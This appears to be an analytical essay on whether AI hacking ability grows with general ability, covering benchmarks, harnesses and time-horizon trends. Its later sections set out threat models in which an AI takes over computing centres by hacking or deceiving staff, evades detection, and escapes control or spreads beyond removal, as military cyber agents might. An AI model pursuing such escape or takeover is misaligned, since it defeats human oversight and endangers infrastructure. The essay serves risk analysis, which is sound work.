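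ExploitBench, which divides exploit writing into 16 smaller abilities and tests each one, offers some support for this explanation. All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress towards controlling anything, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's main internal defence. Successive models got further through the same sequence of abilities, as they would if one underlying ability were rising.

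Anthropic's harness was also simple. Carlini and colleagues used much the same file-by-file search he had run with earlier Claude models. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Since the harness had hardly changed, most of the improvement must have come from the model, though this doesn't show which part of its training was responsible.

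### The by-product claim

AISI reached a similar conclusion after testing another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It published the results on 30 April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*). GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI suggested that hacking skill may be emerging as a by-product of more general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

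The timing is some evidence that hacking ability rises with general ability. If hacking ability depended on a special programme at one company, a rival would be unlikely to match it within weeks. Both companies had been improving their models' coding and reasoning for years, and the cyber time horizons that AISI measures had been growing about as fast as the ones METR measures for general software work. But both companies may have trained on security tasks at the same time, since they watch each other closely and sell to the same customers.

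In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) reviews the evidence, including a test by the security company XBOW in which models looked for flaws in websites. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 when the models had to reason from a website's code without probing the live site. The reviewer takes this as support for Anthropic's claim, because reading code is a general skill.

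The ExploitBench results are harder to fit with the idea of a single curve. GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on AISI's tasks, but on ExploitBench it gained full control of V8 in at most two of the 41 cases. If hacking were one ability, two models that are level on most security tasks should not differ tenfold on exploit writing. The gap is partly explained by AISI having compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, as a commenter on the review points out. All-or-nothing scoring may explain more of it. Still, Anthropic's model may have had something specific to exploit writing that OpenAI's lacked.

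Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published a comparison of two versions of a model, one trained with security tasks and one without, which would prove the claim. Anthropic knows what it trained on, so its statement deserves some weight. But it is unclear what "explicitly" rules out. Training a model to fix ordinary software includes a lot of work on crashes and memory errors, and some of the bugs it fixes will be vulnerabilities.

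### Machines built only to hack

The clearest evidence that hacking ability can exist without general ability comes from the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which predates today's language models. Seven machines attacked one another's software and defended their own, with no human help. Each had to analyse programs it had never seen, find the flaws, write exploits for them and repair its own copies. The machines relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes, and symbolic execution, which treats the program as a set of equations and solves them for an input that reaches a chosen line of code. The winner, Mayhem, could find and exploit flaws in minutes but could not understand a sentence of English, so its general ability (*g*) was close to zero and all of its ability was specific to hacking (*s*).

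But DARPA had made the problem much easier by running the programs on a specially built operating system with seven basic functions, while an ordinary one has hundreds. Mayhem then competed against human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last. It was also limited to flaws that show up as a program misusing its memory. It could not detect a flaw that lets one customer of a website read another customer's orders, because such a flaw doesn't cause a crash and recognizing it requires understanding what a customer is.

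DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 and used real open-source software. One system found 77% of the planted flaws, and the finalists repaired most of the flaws they found. The finalists' systems still used fuzzing, but combined it with general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were particularly useful for writing repairs. A system only had to supply an input that triggered the flaw. It didn't have to produce a full exploit or break into a network.

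Both contests show that *s* can be large. But between 2016 and 2025, specialised systems moved from a toy operating system to real software, and the main addition was general-purpose models. Their owners can improve these systems by swapping in a newer model, so the systems' ability depends partly on general progress, though they can still be much better at their one job than the model alone.

### Targeted training as an explanation

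The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), proposes a different explanation of Mythos Preview's skill. He suspects that it was the first model whose developers seriously trained it to attack and defend software. They would have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries a task, software checks whether it succeeded, and training makes the successful behaviour more common. He considers hacking almost perfect for this method because practice takes few resources and checking is automatic. Anthropic already had practice environments for programming. It also had security tests for checking whether its models were dangerous, and could easily have turned those into training tasks.

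His main evidence is the pattern of scores. Mythos Preview improved hugely on security, substantially on software engineering and less on most other things. Existing models beat it on some tests. He argues that making a model bigger usually brings broad but modest gains, so when one skill jumps, it is usually because somebody worked on it. Models had improved in this way at mathematical olympiads the year before.

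Millidge says he has no inside information and holds the opinion tentatively. His guess conflicts with Anthropic's direct statement about its own training, and the arithmetic of all-or-nothing tests could also explain the jump. The general argument is stronger than the specific guess, because even if Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview this way, another developer could use the method, which has worked on other tasks with checkable answers.

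But his account also requires general ability. A model learns from this kind of training only if it sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds once in 50 attempts, 5,000 attempts give it about 100 successes to learn from, but if it succeeds once in a million, they will almost certainly give it none. Millidge says existing programming skill is what lets a model succeed often enough to learn. So *s* can be large, but only after *g* has passed a minimum, which current open-weight models may already have done. He expects them to reach similar hacking ability within about a year of April 2026.

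Strong coding skill is therefore necessary under both explanations, but they differ on whether it is enough. If hacking is a by-product of coding skill, no company can build an excellent AI programmer that isn't also a capable hacker. A company can leave hacking out if it takes targeted training, but anyone with a good enough base model can then add it.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist of AISLE, argues that much of the skill never depended on a leading model. AISLE sells a security system that competes with Anthropic's models, so he has an interest in the answer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents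 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The models' results differed sharply on a subtler flaw, which had survived in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and only one small model explained it in full.

The rankings also changed from task to task. One test used a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small open models correctly identified it as safe, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. Fort calls this a "jagged" frontier, meaning that ability varies unevenly between tasks. If hacking skill simply followed general ability, the larger models should have done better. But one example is not much evidence, and it tests how well a model traces data through a program more than how well it hacks.

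The obvious objection is that recognising a flaw in the right twenty lines is far easier than finding those lines among millions. Fort himself says he did not test discovery from start to finish. In the review, the penetration tester adds that Fort's question about the OpenBSD code gave a strong hint by mentioning the specific kind of arithmetic involved.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and asked them to find a vulnerability, eight times per model. None found either flaw reliably. For the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 flagged the wrong part of the file all eight times. When Semgrep gave it only the function containing the flaw, it identified at least two of the flaw's three components all eight times, so it was able to understand the flaw but had failed to locate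 it in the full file.

Eight attempts is a small sample, and results vary with the set-up. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security firm Vidoc repeated the OpenBSD test, Opus 4.6 found the flaw in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Mythos Preview also had the advantage of many runs, about a thousand on OpenBSD, which cost Anthropic just under $20,000. But each run searched a different file, so the model probably had few tries at the file with the flaw.

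A more serious problem is false alarms. Fort gave six models the FreeBSD code from before and after the repair, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. Only one accepted the repaired code every time, and four wrongly flagged it in most or all of their runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed, and a model flags all ten along with half of the sound ones. It produces about 5,000 reports, of which only one in 500 is real. Such a model could be useless for finding flaws unless something else filters its reports.

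That filter can be ordinary software, so the weaknesses of small models don't settle whether hacking ability rises with general ability. In the discussion under the penetration tester's review, Fort says that AISLE's complete system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview had scanned the library and the maintainers had fixed what it found. The maintainers accepted all six as genuine. On curl, a specialised system that runs on general-purpose models from several companies was better at finding vulnerabilities than Anthropic's model with a simple harness. Firefox gives the opposite impression. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for an earlier version. Epoch AI notes that Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw.

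### How much the harness contributes

AISLE's result suggests that the software around a model, called its harness, can make up for a weaker model. The most striking example is AgentFlow, which designs harnesses automatically. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, the paper that introduces it, starts from the observation that changing only the harness can change a model's success rate several-fold. AgentFlow optimises the harness by changing which roles the copies of the model play, which tools they have and how they pass on results, then keeping what works.

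According to a summary by Riegler and colleagues, the same model scored anywhere from about 20% to about 80% on a benchmark of 89 tasks, depending on its harness. The researchers then ran AgentFlow with an open-weight model on a widely used web browser and found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities. The browser's developer confirmed all ten and rated two as critical. The search took a lot of computing power, with 192 specialised processors running for seven days, but it did not need a restricted model.

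This is good evidence that an attacker could reach part of level 2 with a model well below the best, but weaker evidence that hacking is separate from general ability. The 89 tasks covered many kinds of command-line work, so a good harness also makes a model better at tasks unrelated to security, and some of what looks like *s* is an increase in *g*.

Riegler and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the contributions of the model and the harness more cleanly. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. With a harness that included pattern-matching rules and hand-made test inputs, the system found all nine. Without those parts, the model could not trigger any of them. The perfect score means little because the researchers had tuned the harness against these same nine flaws. The language model also added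 almost nothing to the conventional tools, so the system was in effect similar to the machines of 2016.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) provides a more realistic case. It compares general-purpose agents with a specialised one, SLYP, on commercial software whose source code is secret. The study has uncovered 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows, for which the researchers received $203,000 in rewards. The general-purpose agents came close to SLYP at finding flaws but struggled to prove that the flaws were real. Once the researchers gave them SLYP's tools for exploring and debugging programs, they became competitive at that too. Most of SLYP's advantage was in its tools, and anyone who has those tools can attach them to the next general-purpose model.

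### Which steps can be separated

Finding vulnerabilities looks like the part of hacking that depends least on general ability. Machines with no general ability found them in simplified software in 2016, and harnesses built around fairly ordinary models now find them in browsers and in libraries as heavily audited as curl. Stronger models still seem to be better at finding the subtlest flaws.

The evidence on exploit writing is less clear. The machines of 2016 could write exploits only where DARPA had removed most of the difficulty. Against V8 with its defences on, only Mythos Preview got full control in the standard harness, and a proprietary harness raised another model's total to only two. Fort himself thinks small models probably reach their limit at exploit writing. They could discuss how an exploit might work, but none found Mythos Preview's way around a tight space limit in the FreeBSD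 attack, though several suggested untested alternatives. Because exploits are easy to check, targeted training should also help most with this skill, so *s* for exploit writing may grow quickly once someone has an adequate base model.

There is little sign that an AI could carry out a whole attack without general ability. Anthropic points out that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and nobody has shown a narrow system that does all of these. AISI's cyber ranges test some of this work, though without active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by more on these ranges than on short security tasks. One of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of an attack and then stalled. This pattern would make sense if the skills for short tasks are easy to copy and long operations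 depend on general ability. But AISI warns that it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it cannot plan and keep going for that long.

Experiments could answer most of these questions. The most direct would test the by-product claim by training two copies of a model identically, except that one copy's training would include no security tasks. Anthropic's explanation would be right if both copies wrote exploits equally well, and Millidge's would be right if the copy without security training fell far behind. A developer could run this experiment today, although it would be expensive.

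A second experiment would hold general ability constant. Researchers would take an older model, give it the best available security training and harness, and measure its hacking performance at each step. They would also need to vary the model while keeping the harness fixed, which Riegler and colleagues call the natural complement to their own study. Waiting to see whether open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview by April 2027, as Millidge expects, is a poor substitute, because the general ability of those models will have improved too.

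The stalled operations need a different test. Researchers could restart a model from the step where it stopped and, in separate runs, give it either the missing security technique or a clear record of what it had done and what remained. If the technique let it continue, security training could probably enable a fairly ordinary model to complete a whole attack. If only the record helped, the model would lack the ability to keep track of long work, which it also needs for most other skilled jobs, and level 3 would have to wait for general progress.

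## The case that the gravest cyber threats wait for AGI

A third view is that only the lower threat levels will arrive before AGI. AI might help criminals and find flaws at scale while it is still worse than people at most jobs. But running a whole operation against a defended target, or causing a global catastrophe, would require it to plan, adapt and use good judgement for weeks. An AI that could do that would be close to AGI, so these threats, levels 3 and 4, would arrive with AGI or after it.

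Writers on superintelligence pictured hacking in much this way. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation and technological research among the "superpowers" that a superintelligent AI could use to take over the world. In Bostrom's account, the AI is good at hacking because it is good at everything. This leaves open how capable an AI must be to do the same damage, and the third view depends on the answer.

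### Grading attacks by the AI they need

Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* divides the skills needed for a cyberattack into narrow technical ones and broad agentic ones ("agentic" describes AI that takes a series of actions towards a goal). Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are narrow skills. They have a clear goal and test of success, and except at the most advanced levels they don't require strategic decisions or long chains of reasoning. Broad skills are for open-ended tasks in messy surroundings, such as researching someone well enough to write a convincing phishing email, choosing a company worth holding to ransom, and laundering the money.

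For the broad skills, the Institute describes three levels of AI.

1. GPT-4 stands for the best language models of late 2024.
2. Agentic AI may be no more intelligent or knowledgeable than GPT-4, but it can carry out a long series of actions in a messy environment with reasonable reliability.
3. AGI is at least as capable as a typical expert at most commonplace tasks, and learns new skills as efficiently as a person does. This is close to definition 1.

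In May 2025 the Institute wrote that the second level did not yet exist, at least in a form that would have a major impact on cybersecurity. About a year later, Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AI has therefore made a good start on the second level, although nobody was defending that network.

The second level is a problem for the third view, because an attack that requires persistence and reliability but no more intelligence than GPT-4 had doesn't require AGI. An attacker could also put an agentic AI in charge and give it special-purpose systems for the technical steps, a combination that the Golden Gate Institute expects some attacks to need. The third view is right only if attacks on defended targets require more than these capabilities.

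The Institute also gives two reasons, unrelated to intelligence, why a threat could come after AGI. Even an AGI might need extra training for a particular task, as people do, and the training material could be hard to get. Advanced systems also cost so much to develop that most attackers would have to wait for a well-funded organisation to release one.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) grades AI by its capability rather than grading attacks. At the "status quo" level, AI is a fallible assistant that makes people faster. "Reliable and independent" AI can do common, well-documented work without someone checking every step. "Expert" AI can take a general instruction, choose its own course of action, and handle rare tasks for which little data exists. AI at the "hard limits" level is better than any human expert and is limited only by things like mathematical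 proof and the capacity of a network connection.

On this scale, the difficulty of a level 3 operation depends on the target. Reliable and independent AI might be enough to rob a company with poor security, because well-known methods would work. Robbing a bank with a good security team would take expert AI, because the attacker would have to improvise. Level 3 operations could become possible against weak targets years before they are possible against strong ones. Many important targets are weak. Lohn notes that small organisations, which can't afford the best defenders, make up much of US critical infrastructure.

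Lohn warns that an AI's abilities may not advance together. It might find vulnerabilities with an expert's originality but still write code too unreliable to use without checking. This supports the third view, because impressive results at level 2 don't guarantee level 3.

But AI's uneven abilities could also favour hacking. No human is an expert in every branch of cybersecurity, and an AI could practise against itself in simulated battles, as machines did with chess and Go. Lohn thinks this makes it more plausible that AI will surpass the best human experts in cybersecurity than in fields where it has to learn from people. A government with classified data and tools might lead the world in AI for hacking without leading in AI generally. However, simulated opponents behave like the defenders their designers know about. Defensive AI has struggled to keep up with new attacks because there is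 little data on them, and an AI attacker would have the same trouble with new defences.

### What a long operation requires

A "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" is an AI that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. It must be at least as capable as ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. That is level 3 on a five-level scale that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, uses for attackers. The scale runs from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a major state that puts a thousand people and $1 billion into one operation. Ransomware gangs such as Conti and REvil belong at level 3, so an AI that could replace one of them would be a level 3 threat too.

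The gravest cyber threats would require more than skill at breaking in. Somebody also has to obtain computers and money, keep the software running, coordinate many copies of the AI, avoid being shut down, and change methods when the defenders respond. Much of this resembles running a small company. People could do some of it for the AI, but the more they do, the easier it becomes to trace the attack to them. An agent that had escaped its operators would have to do all of it alone.

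The length of a cyber campaign is another obstacle for AI. Human intruders take about 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine to a second, about 11 hours to attack the system that controls user accounts, three days to copy data out, and four days to launch ransomware. A whole campaign lasts months or years. The one that spread through SolarWinds software ran for nine to fifteen months. An AI with a time horizon of a few hours could do several of these steps but could not reliably run the whole campaign. One rough guess is that a full operation requires a horizon of about a working month.

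A horizon at 50% success may also overstate what an AI can do on a live network, where one mistake can end the operation. METR found that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% success, but only 55 minutes at 80%. If an agent had to stay hidden for 60 days and had a 5% chance each day of making a mistake that exposed it, it would succeed about 5% of the time (0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.05). To succeed in half its attempts, it would have to reduce the daily risk to about 1%.

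In early 2026, AI systems still struggled with long operations in the way Bengio and colleagues had described. The usual tests provide little evidence about some other skills, such as staying hidden for months or outwitting an opponent who is fighting back. If an operation needs all these skills, the slowest to develop determines when level 3 arrives. METR's results from July 2025 show how far apart skills can be. Horizons for operating ordinary programs and websites, which attackers use for much of their background research, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for writing software, a gap of five to seven doublings.

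Better tools can close some of the gap. Researchers have given models software designed for attacks on several machines, and the models completed exercises on realistic networks without human help. The software handled some of the organisation the models were bad at. It is less clear that software can supply judgement, for instance about whether defenders who have been quiet for a week have missed the attack or are watching it.

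All this makes a good case that level 3 against strong targets needs several general abilities, but not that it needs AGI. An AI could plan for a month and learn from its mistakes but still be a poor accountant, teacher or designer, and so fall short of definition 1. However, progress in long-term planning and recovering from errors would probably bring AGI closer too. The third view is therefore more convincing as a reason to expect a short lead at level 3 than to expect no lead.

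### How the ability could arrive suddenly

Even if the gravest threats need so much, there may be no visible warning as AI gets close to posing them. This is the main argument against waiting until then to act. One commenter made it in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion among people who work on AI safety. The commenter imagined an AI that takes over somebody else's computing centre, by hacking or by deceiving the staff, and expands into it. The AI then uses the extra computing power to take over better-protected centres, and so on. Finally, it defends itself and works out how to take over or neutralise the rest of the world.

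The commenter argued that this plan is all or nothing. An AI with a low chance of taking each centre would almost certainly be caught early, so few would try and those that did would fail quickly. The plan becomes feasible above some threshold of skill, so an AI's power would jump when it crossed that threshold, even if its skill rose smoothly.

Epidemics have the same property. Let *R* be the average number of new centres that the AI takes from each centre before defenders shut that one down. If *R* is below 1, the takeover dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) centres, counting the first. That is two centres when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1.1, the number of new centres grows by 10% each round and reaches about 117 in the fiftieth. A small increase in *R*, from 0.9 to 1.1, turns a minor incident into one that keeps growing until something stops it. If the extra computing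 power also makes the AI a better hacker, *R* rises as it spreads.

Sotala had argued in 2012, and again with Roman Yampolskiy in 2015, that an AI might use a security flaw to copy itself onto many computers. The commenter added that each successful hack helps with the next, and contrasted this with "hardware overhang", a better-known argument for a sudden jump. According to that argument, the world already has plenty of computing power when someone discovers how to build a powerful AI, so the AI can use it all at once. The commenter objected that a slightly worse AI would have used the same computers a little earlier, making the change gradual. Another participant replied that the slightly worse AI might lack the crucial discovery. The hacking argument avoids this dispute because its threshold comes from the chance of being caught.

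Sotala replied in the same thread that the AI need not be a superintelligence. A "dumb" AGI might carry out the plan if its hacking could "snowball into a world takeover", which would make hacking one of Sotala's crucial capabilities. On this account, the danger could come before superintelligence, but it would still come from an AGI. To show that the danger could also come before AGI, someone would have to show that a system without general intelligence could carry out the plan.

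It might manage the early stages. Many copies can share the work of finding flaws, so more computers would help it find more. More copies would help less with judgement, because if the model misreads a warning sign, every copy will misread it. The last stage, overpowering the rest of the world, seems to require planning that only a very general AI could do. But an AI could reach level 4 without finishing the plan. If it occupied a large share of the world's computing centres, the hospitals and banks that relied on them might stop working, and trying to remove it could cause further damage.

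### Whether warnings would come first

One reply in the thread was that slightly less advanced AI systems would already have attacked the easy targets, so the centres that were easiest to take would no longer be available by the time an AI was good enough to try the whole plan. The commenter who passed on this reply thought it came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's second interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but was not sure. In that interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano is sceptical of confident claims that AI progress will be extremely rapid. He also expects progress to be more gradual if it depends mainly on computing power than if clever ideas can drive it quickly.

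The reply assumes that people repair flaws faster than AI improves. After a break-in, the next attacker can use the same vulnerability unless the owner has fixed it. Suppose a new AI would have an *R* of 2 if nobody had repaired anything, and attacks by a weaker AI prompt owners to fix half of the remaining weak centres every three months. If the new AI arrives six months after the weaker one, only a quarter of the weak centres are left, so *R* falls to about 0.5 and the takeover dies out. If it arrives after one month, nearly 80% are left, *R* is about 1.6, and the takeover spreads.

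As the commenter pointed out, the reply also fails if AI progress is already jumping, because no slightly weaker system would have come first. But assuming such a jump in order to reject the reply is circular, since the threshold argument was supposed to prove the jump.

The threshold argument, that hardly anyone will try before success is likely, has a similar weakness. It may be true of taking over the world, but criminals attack computing centres for more modest reasons, and a gang that takes three centres and loses them a week later may still have made money. A participant in the thread also suggested that AIs which care little about the future might take risky gambles, producing more early failures that people could learn from, but added that such AIs might readily gamble with the whole world too.

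In the other reply, a participant wondered how an AI could take over a second computing centre before anyone detected it in the first, which the owners would then presumably shut down. Whether early detection is enough also depends on how quickly the flaw the AI used is repaired. Shutting down one centre removes the copies there but doesn't protect other centres with the same flaw. The owners have to work out how the AI got in, tell everyone else and get the flaw fixed before the AI uses it again. If a human intruder can get from machine to machine in under an hour, a repair that takes weeks is too late. But if each centre has different flaws, the AI has to start again at every one, and detection gives defenders much more time.

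Intruders can also go unnoticed for long periods. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* lists several breaches in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection, including thefts from the insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T. An AI that used a data centre's processors at full power would be easier to notice than a thief copying files, because the owner pays for the electricity and sells the computing time. An AI that kept to idle machines might escape notice, but it would gain less of the computing power that its later steps depend on.

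Even if smaller incidents come first, people have to respond to them properly. One participant in the thread expected less catastrophic failures to appear before the worst ones, for the same underlying reasons, and thought people would notice them, understand them and fix the cause. The participant acknowledged that others might doubt this and expect people to just "apply a bandaid". Another participant expected very capable systems to fail in new ways, so people would learn the wrong lessons from earlier failures.

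The optimistic position is more plausible for hacking than for many other dangers, because a break-in usually exposes a particular flaw that someone can repair. Relatedly, Christiano says in the interview with Wiblin that people can agree more easily that there is a problem when the near misses are clearer. The Hugging Face breach may be a recent near miss of this kind. *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem* reports that OpenAI has published a post-mortem on it.

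### Military cyber agents

The threshold argument starts with an AI that tries to acquire more computers. In *Military AI Cyber Agents* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar describe a similar danger from a weapon that a government builds on purpose. They argue in four steps that such a weapon could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

1. AI tools can already handle almost every stage of an attack.
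2. Somebody will be able to combine these tools into one agent that needs no human direction.
3. Governments will build such agents, aim them at essential services and deploy them too soon.
4. An agent that escapes control could spread so widely that nobody could be sure of removing it.

For the first step, Dubber and Lazar go through the "Cyber Kill Chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the goal. They find AI tools for the first six. Their evidence was mixed, with some from laboratory demonstrations and some from state hackers asking a chatbot for advice, which is only level 1. Later models' results on exploit writing have made this step much stronger.

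Dubber and Lazar call the seventh stage, in which the attacker chooses and carries out actions inside the network, the weakest link. They admit that success in hacking contests is little evidence of success against real networks, which are far messier.

The second step depends on that weak link. Dubber and Lazar imagine an "operations module" that makes the plan and gives orders to the other tools. They say the remaining problem is integration, not fundamental capability. But the module would have to supply the planning and judgement that the third view says AI lacks, and they concede that a reliable one is still only a possibility. They expect it because time horizons are growing. That is a reasonable bet, and models have become much better at long tasks since 2025, but the same growth is bringing AGI closer, so this step doesn't show that the agents will come first.

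Dubber and Lazar also consider the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile because AI often fails in unfamiliar situations. They reply that a computer network is easier to understand than a battlefield, since messages follow fixed formats and carry labels identifying what they are. Even very simple programs can do great damage on a network. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt to what they found, yet they spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage.

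This is a better point against the third view than anything in the first two steps, because it shows that an attack's damage need not depend on the attacker's intelligence. If a crude program can do that much harm by accident or luck, a moderately capable AI might do far more without being an AGI. But $14 billion is well short of a global catastrophe, and an attacker can't learn how a company or a power grid works from labels on messages.

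The third step rests on two motives. A government that can threaten another country's electricity, fuel and water can put pressure on it. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think rivalry will push governments to deploy these weapons before testing them fully. The motives are real, but they also give governments a reason to keep control of the weapons. A threat works best if the government making it can call off the attack in return for a concession, which it can't do if the agent ignores orders.

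The third view also may not hold if humans direct the attack. A military could have its own officers choose the targets, plan the campaign and judge the enemy's response, while AI finds the flaws and writes the exploits. The AI would not need to reach level 3. The attack could still cause a catastrophe, because the AI would let a few hundred people attack as many targets as tens of thousands could before. Level 4 might then come before level 3, and well before AGI.

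The fourth step is the hardest for the AI. A robot weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself onto other computers. Dubber and Lazar think an agent could spread its parts across many machines and replace any that people removed. They accept that a large model spread across distant machines would run slowly, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years. An escaped agent would also have to keep finding new computers, stick to its own goal and resist everyone trying to remove it, including the government that built it. The first military agents probably couldn't do all this, even if they were good at the missions they were built for.

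Two of the paper's comparisons make its conclusion weaker than it seems. Its examples of catastrophe begin with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk was ten million deaths, so an attack could count as a catastrophe in the paper but fall far below that threshold. The paper also compares its agents with superintelligence rather than AGI. Suppose AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, and a government builds the first working military agent in 2028. Dubber and Lazar would be right if superintelligence came much later, but the agent would still have arrived after AGI under definition 2.

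## How fast hacking ability has grown beside general ability

Whether AI becomes a serious cyber threat before it reaches AGI depends partly on how fast its hacking ability grows compared with its general ability. Since 2025, three studies have measured hacking ability in time horizons, as METR does for software work. They found that the best models' hacking horizons have recently doubled every 4.7 to 5.7 months. Horizons on METR's software tasks have doubled slightly faster, so by this measure hacking has roughly kept pace with software engineering. AI seems to be further behind on other office work, though that is harder to measure.

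### Three estimates of the cyber time horizon

All three studies use METR's method, or something close to it, and fit a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*. Better models have a higher *α*, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero. For the 80% horizon, the right-hand side must equal log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so this horizon is shorter by a factor of 2<sup>1.39/*β*</sup>. If every model has the same *β*, this factor is also the same for every model, and the two horizons double at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared *β* predicted METR's results better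 than separate values on almost every measure they tried, so it is reasonable to compare a doubling time at 80% success with one at 50%.

The earliest estimate for hacking came from a software engineer's hobby project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which combined five benchmarks with 552 tasks in total. The tasks ranged from commands that an expert types in a second to a competition puzzle that took the first successful team 25 hours. The project covered models from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). The best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about six minutes. This task length, called the time horizon, doubled about every five months.

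Peters acknowledges several weaknesses. Each model had only one try at each task, which may be why the small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3. Peters estimated most of the human times with an AI's help, relying on it most for long, complicated tasks. The two oldest models got an automatic zero on all the competition puzzles. Several models searched the web for published solutions until Peters restricted their internet access.

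Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, improved on this in 2026 by involving ten professional security experts and adding benchmarks made from real past vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had the longest horizons, at about three hours.

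Lyptus measured those horizons with a budget of two million tokens. Raising the budget to ten million increased the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is almost 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the growth rate Lyptus measured.

AISI published the third estimate in May 2026. Its tasks are self-contained, and each requires a model to find and exploit a weakness. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It measures the horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard, and on that measure Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

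In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The test had no harder tasks, so AISI could not measure the two models' full horizons or tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

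For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period, also at 80% success. Including Mythos Preview shortened it to 4.0 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 552 hacking and command-line tasks | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 50% | About 3 hours, or 10.5 with more tokens | 5.7 months since 2024 |
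| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking tasks of up to 12 hours | 80% | Too long to measure for the newest models | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | Software tasks | 80% | Not part of the comparison | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

### What near-equal rates imply

AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 months for software are too close to show which is growing faster, because leaving out a single model can move the hacking figure anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Even if both figures were exact, the difference would be small. In a year, the software horizon would become 7.2 times as long and the hacking horizon 5.9 times as long, putting hacking about a fifth further behind.

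The other two studies disagree about which is growing faster. Peters compared a doubling time of five months for hacking with the seven months that METR was then reporting for software, so hacking looked faster. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking is longer than the roughly four months in METR's data for recent models, so hacking looks slower. In both comparisons, the hacking and software figures cover slightly different periods.

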